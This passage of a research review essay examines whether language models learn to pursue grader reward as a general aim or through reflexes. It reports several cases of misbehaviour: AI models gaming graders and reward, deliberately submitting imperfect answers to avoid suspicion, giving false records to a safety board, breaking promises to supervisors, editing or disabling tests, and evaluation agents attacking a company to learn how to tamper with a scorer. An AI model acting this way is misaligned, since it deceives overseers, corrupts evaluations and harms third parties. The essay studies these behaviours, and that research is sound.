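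The model's incentives also mattered. In one quiz, the model read that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment, and it increasingly discussed being evaluated during training. When the researchers changed the rule so that scoring below that level would block deployment, these discussions did not increase. If they were a reflex that any mention of an evaluation could trigger, they would have increased in both versions.

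But more reasoning about reward didn't always change the model's behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it considered more ideas about what would earn reward as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Its reasoning may not have determined its choice.

Later safety training had mixed effects. In the test with the records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

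Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study of hacking and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because o3 had rarely succeeded at hacking during the training they examined. But it suggests that a model can learn to think a lot about graders without developing the broader misalignment that Anthropic saw.

Other models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.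 When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation affected what the model did whether or not it wrote about the grader.

### A general aim or a collection of reflexes?

Models that think about graders also have many learned heuristics. In *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025), Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested how this thinking and the heuristics could work together. A training-gamer is a model that tries to score well in training, whether it wants the score itself or something a high score would help it get. Hebbar argues that such a model can rely on learned heuristics in familiar situations, without reasoning about the score before every action, and reason explicitly when it has grounds to distrust the heuristics.

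Suppose a model faces 80 familiar tasks and 20 unfamiliar ones. Its heuristics succeed on 90 per cent of the familiar tasks and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while reasoning from scratch about how to score well succeeds on 70 per cent of either kind. Heuristics alone would complete 76 tasks, and reasoning alone would complete 70. A model that used heuristics for the familiar tasks and reasoning for the rest would complete 86. The numbers are invented, and to reach 86 the model would also have to learn to tell the two kinds of task apart.

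In this account, the heuristics serve a general aim. A training-gamer might check its work or edit a test without thinking about the score, but it would give up either habit if that habit no longer raised the score. This resembles Dezfouli and Balleine's proposal that people choose whole habitual sequences to reach a goal. Finding many heuristics in a model therefore wouldn't rule out a general aim.

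*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that much of what annoys users is reflex. For example, a model that exaggerates its success may have learned to do so because exaggeration once impressed a grader. Nostalgebraist has found it easy to get Claude Opus to acknowledge that a user dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. A model trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, should change its behavior.

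The reasons a model writes could then be justifications for what it was already inclined to do. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes o3 performing "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to interpret its situation so that a misaligned action was what the developers wanted. If the inclination came before the interpretation, o3 was behaving much like the coffee drinkers who explained their habit by saying they were tired.

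Another reader doubted that reflexes and pursuit are so different. With more varied training, a reflex could come to depend on more features of the situation, including conclusions the model had reached while reasoning about something else. The Sokoban network supports this to some extent, since its planner consists largely of simple local rules. But the two accounts still make different predictions about what a model will do when a trick stops working:

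| Situation | If the model aims at the score | If its tricks are reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now rewards something else | Switches to the new behaviour | Keeps the old behaviour until further training |
| It learns that the person judging its work dislikes a trick | Drops the trick | Keeps using it |
| It encounters an unfamiliar grader | Tries to find out how it works | Repeats tricks that worked before |

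### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested what happens when a model's beliefs about its grader change. To change these beliefs, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described what the grader rewarded but didn't show any AI system acting on that information. Telling the model about the grader in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because models can recognise this as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants.

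For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and that users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers had to include both parties because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. They then measured how often each copy used a given style:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

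Here p is how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it and users don't, and q is how often it does when users prefer it and the grader doesn't. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The logarithms let the researchers compare styles that a model rarely uses with styles it almost always uses.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trying to please. It failed in three of four tests for the version trained to please users, which on average sided slightly with the grader. They think this version learned its preference less thoroughly, and that the original model already leaned toward the grader.

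The researchers applied the method to four copies of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued, though in some tests the increase was small or uncertain. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed much less. So the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever it learned about authorities.

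In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. Some copies learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others learned the reverse.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
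|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

With these figures, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. The late copy broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it trained on the documents. It almost stopped after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. It had received no new reward for being honest, so a simple reflex wouldn't have changed this way.

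The documents may have affected the model in ways other than changing its beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early copy break its promise less often, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The researchers also studied only one reinforcement learning run, mostly with short tasks. The documents about the grader may have been more persuasive than those about the leadership, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew from the early copy to the late one.

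Højmark and colleagues also tested whether learning a particular hack makes a model adapt more to its grader's preferences. Redwood had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. In simple Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

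The documents never mentioned editing tests, and building a list differently is unrelated to editing tests. The gpt-oss-120b result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a general tendency to follow the grader along with a particular trick. The small change in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader, which may have had little relevance to a model from another company.

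### What happens outside the experiments

An incident in July 2026 bears on how models treat an unfamiliar grader. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour together with Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

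This fits pursuing a score better than repeating an old trick, because learning how a scorer works helps an agent only if it later uses what it learned. But the finding depends on what the agents wrote, and written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does. The finding also doesn't show whether the agents pursued the score for its own sake.

The evidence is less systematic that models keep using a trick after learning that the user dislikes it. It comes mainly from users' experiences, such as nostalgebraist's, which resemble an informal devaluation test. The persistence looks like a habit, though the model could also be aiming to please an imagined grader rather than the user.

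These observations don't necessarily conflict with the results from o3. When one of the paper's authors cited those results in a reply to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist agreed that models adapt to what they believe graders want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this happens in ordinary use. Nostalgebraist reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, doesn't cheat in everyday work. Another user said they had left a coding agent to work until several hundred tests passed, then found that it had disabled 15 of them and written fixed answers for 10 others.

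One reader suggested that the important factor is how long a model works without supervision. Long unattended tasks may resemble training more closely, and they give the model more chances to fail when it attempts the task honestly. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the task and its length the same and changing only whether the model expects a grader to score the result.

Even a model that reliably follows its grader may not want the score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Researchers could test for the difference by convincing the model that a score will have no effect on its training, its deployment or anything else. A model that used the score only as a means should then stop pursuing it, while one that valued it for its own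 sake should continue and change its methods when the grader's preferences changed. A model that continued but kept its old methods would more likely be acting from habit.
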